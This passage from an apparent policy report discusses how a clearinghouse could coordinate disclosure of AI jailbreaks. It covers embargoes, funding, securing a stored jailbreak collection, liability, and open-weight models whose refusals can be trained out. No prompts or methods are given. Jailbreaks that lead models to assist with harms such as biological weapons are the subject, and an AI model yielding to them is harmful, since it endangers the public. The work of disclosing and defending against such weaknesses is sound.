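A coordinator could publish the existence of the weakness, its severity, the affected models and the state of the repair on a fixed date, but keep prompts and harmful outputs confidential while they still worked. The narrower NDA proposed by Gleave and Barton-Cooper would divide findings in much the same way.

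It is harder to decide whether to publish a general description of a weakness. CERT/CC explained each jailbreak in VU#667211 in a few sentences. Those sentences help the makers of smaller chatbots, whom CERT/CC hadn't notified, test their products, but a skilled attacker could also use them as a starting point. CERT/CC considered the weakness low in severity on its own, so the benefit probably outweighed the danger. If a weakness lets users get help with biological weapons, the coordinator should name the affected models and leave out the method.

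### Who pays, and who has control

Testing one jailbreak on many models takes money and trained people, and public calls for reports attract many duplicates. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning rather than exact wording.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper want the participating developers to fund the rewards. This is fair, since the companies profit from the models and benefit from the testing. But a clearinghouse that depends on a few companies for funding may hesitate to give their products bad grades. A fee based on a company's size would reduce this risk, if the company had to commit to paying it for several years. A fee for each confirmed jailbreak would be a mistake, because the companies would save money whenever the clearinghouse rejected a report.

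Government money avoids that conflict but creates another. CISA sponsors CERT/CC, and the suspension of Fable 5 showed that a jailbreak report can lead the US government to restrict a model within days. Companies may be reluctant to cooperate with a coordinator that tells officials about every finding before anyone has tested it. Foreign companies have another reason to be cautious, although the only published reply in VU#667211 came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

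An independent test might have settled the Fable 5 dispute sooner, which is another reason for companies to cooperate. Governments should hear early about jailbreaks that could cause mass harm, but the coordinator should say clearly which claims it has checked.

### Is a shared store of jailbreaks dangerous?

A coordinator that keeps every working jailbreak would be an attractive target for theft. A thief could take methods that still worked on many products, along with notes on which companies had not fixed the weaknesses. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger and designed FLARE-AI so that it doesn't store reports centrally.

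Securing the website does not protect the copies held by recipients. If a report goes to 12 organisations, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is about 11%. Sending the full prompts to every recipient would therefore be careless. An incident database needs only a summary, while the developer of an affected model needs enough detail to reproduce the failure.

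Some jailbreaks are still worth keeping because developers can use them to train classifiers and to check that an old weakness hasn't returned in a new model. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want the clearinghouse to host them securely for the participating companies. It could run many of these tests itself and return only the results, so smaller developers could benefit without holding the collection. It should also store the prompts separately from the list of unrepaired models, so that a thief who got one would not automatically have the other.

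The strictest controls should apply to methods that are new to attackers and concern subjects such as biological weapons, because a leak of those methods would add most to the danger.

### Liability for recorded reports

The clearinghouse would keep a dated copy of its notice, so a company that fears lawsuits could no longer avoid a written record of a known danger. If the company did nothing and someone was later harmed, that record could make a negligence claim easier.

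The same record can help a company that acts, because it would show when the company heard about the weakness, how quickly it responded and whether the repair passed an independent test. Companies that repair weaknesses promptly would therefore have less to fear from the system than those that ignore them.

Companies care about liability. Gleave and Barton-Cooper report that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI. OpenAI later retreated after public criticism, while Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. Lawmakers could offer a narrower protection, so that promptly taking part in disclosure would not by itself count as an admission of fault. A company that ignored a serious report should not get the same protection.

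If an image model produces child sexual abuse material, a researcher who keeps the output as proof can be committing a crime, and no company's safe harbour can make that legal. FLARE-AI refuses such reports and directs people to the authorities. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues examined, only the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, gave guidance on this problem.

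### Released weights and altered copies

Coordination is hardest for models with public weights, because nobody controls all the copies. In *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show ‘profound susceptibility’*, Kelly reports research that found several such models very easy to jailbreak. A criminal can also train the refusals out of a model, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary.

A notice can still help people who use these models for legitimate purposes. A company that has built a customer service chatbot on Model D needs to know that the model rarely refuses harmful requests, so that the company can add a filter or choose another model. The coordinator can tell the developer and the large hosting companies first. Sites that distribute the weights can then put a warning on the pages for the model and its known altered copies.

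Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the problem of flaws that spread through retraining and shared components. Until someone has tested a retrained copy, the coordinator should list it as not known to be either affected or unaffected.
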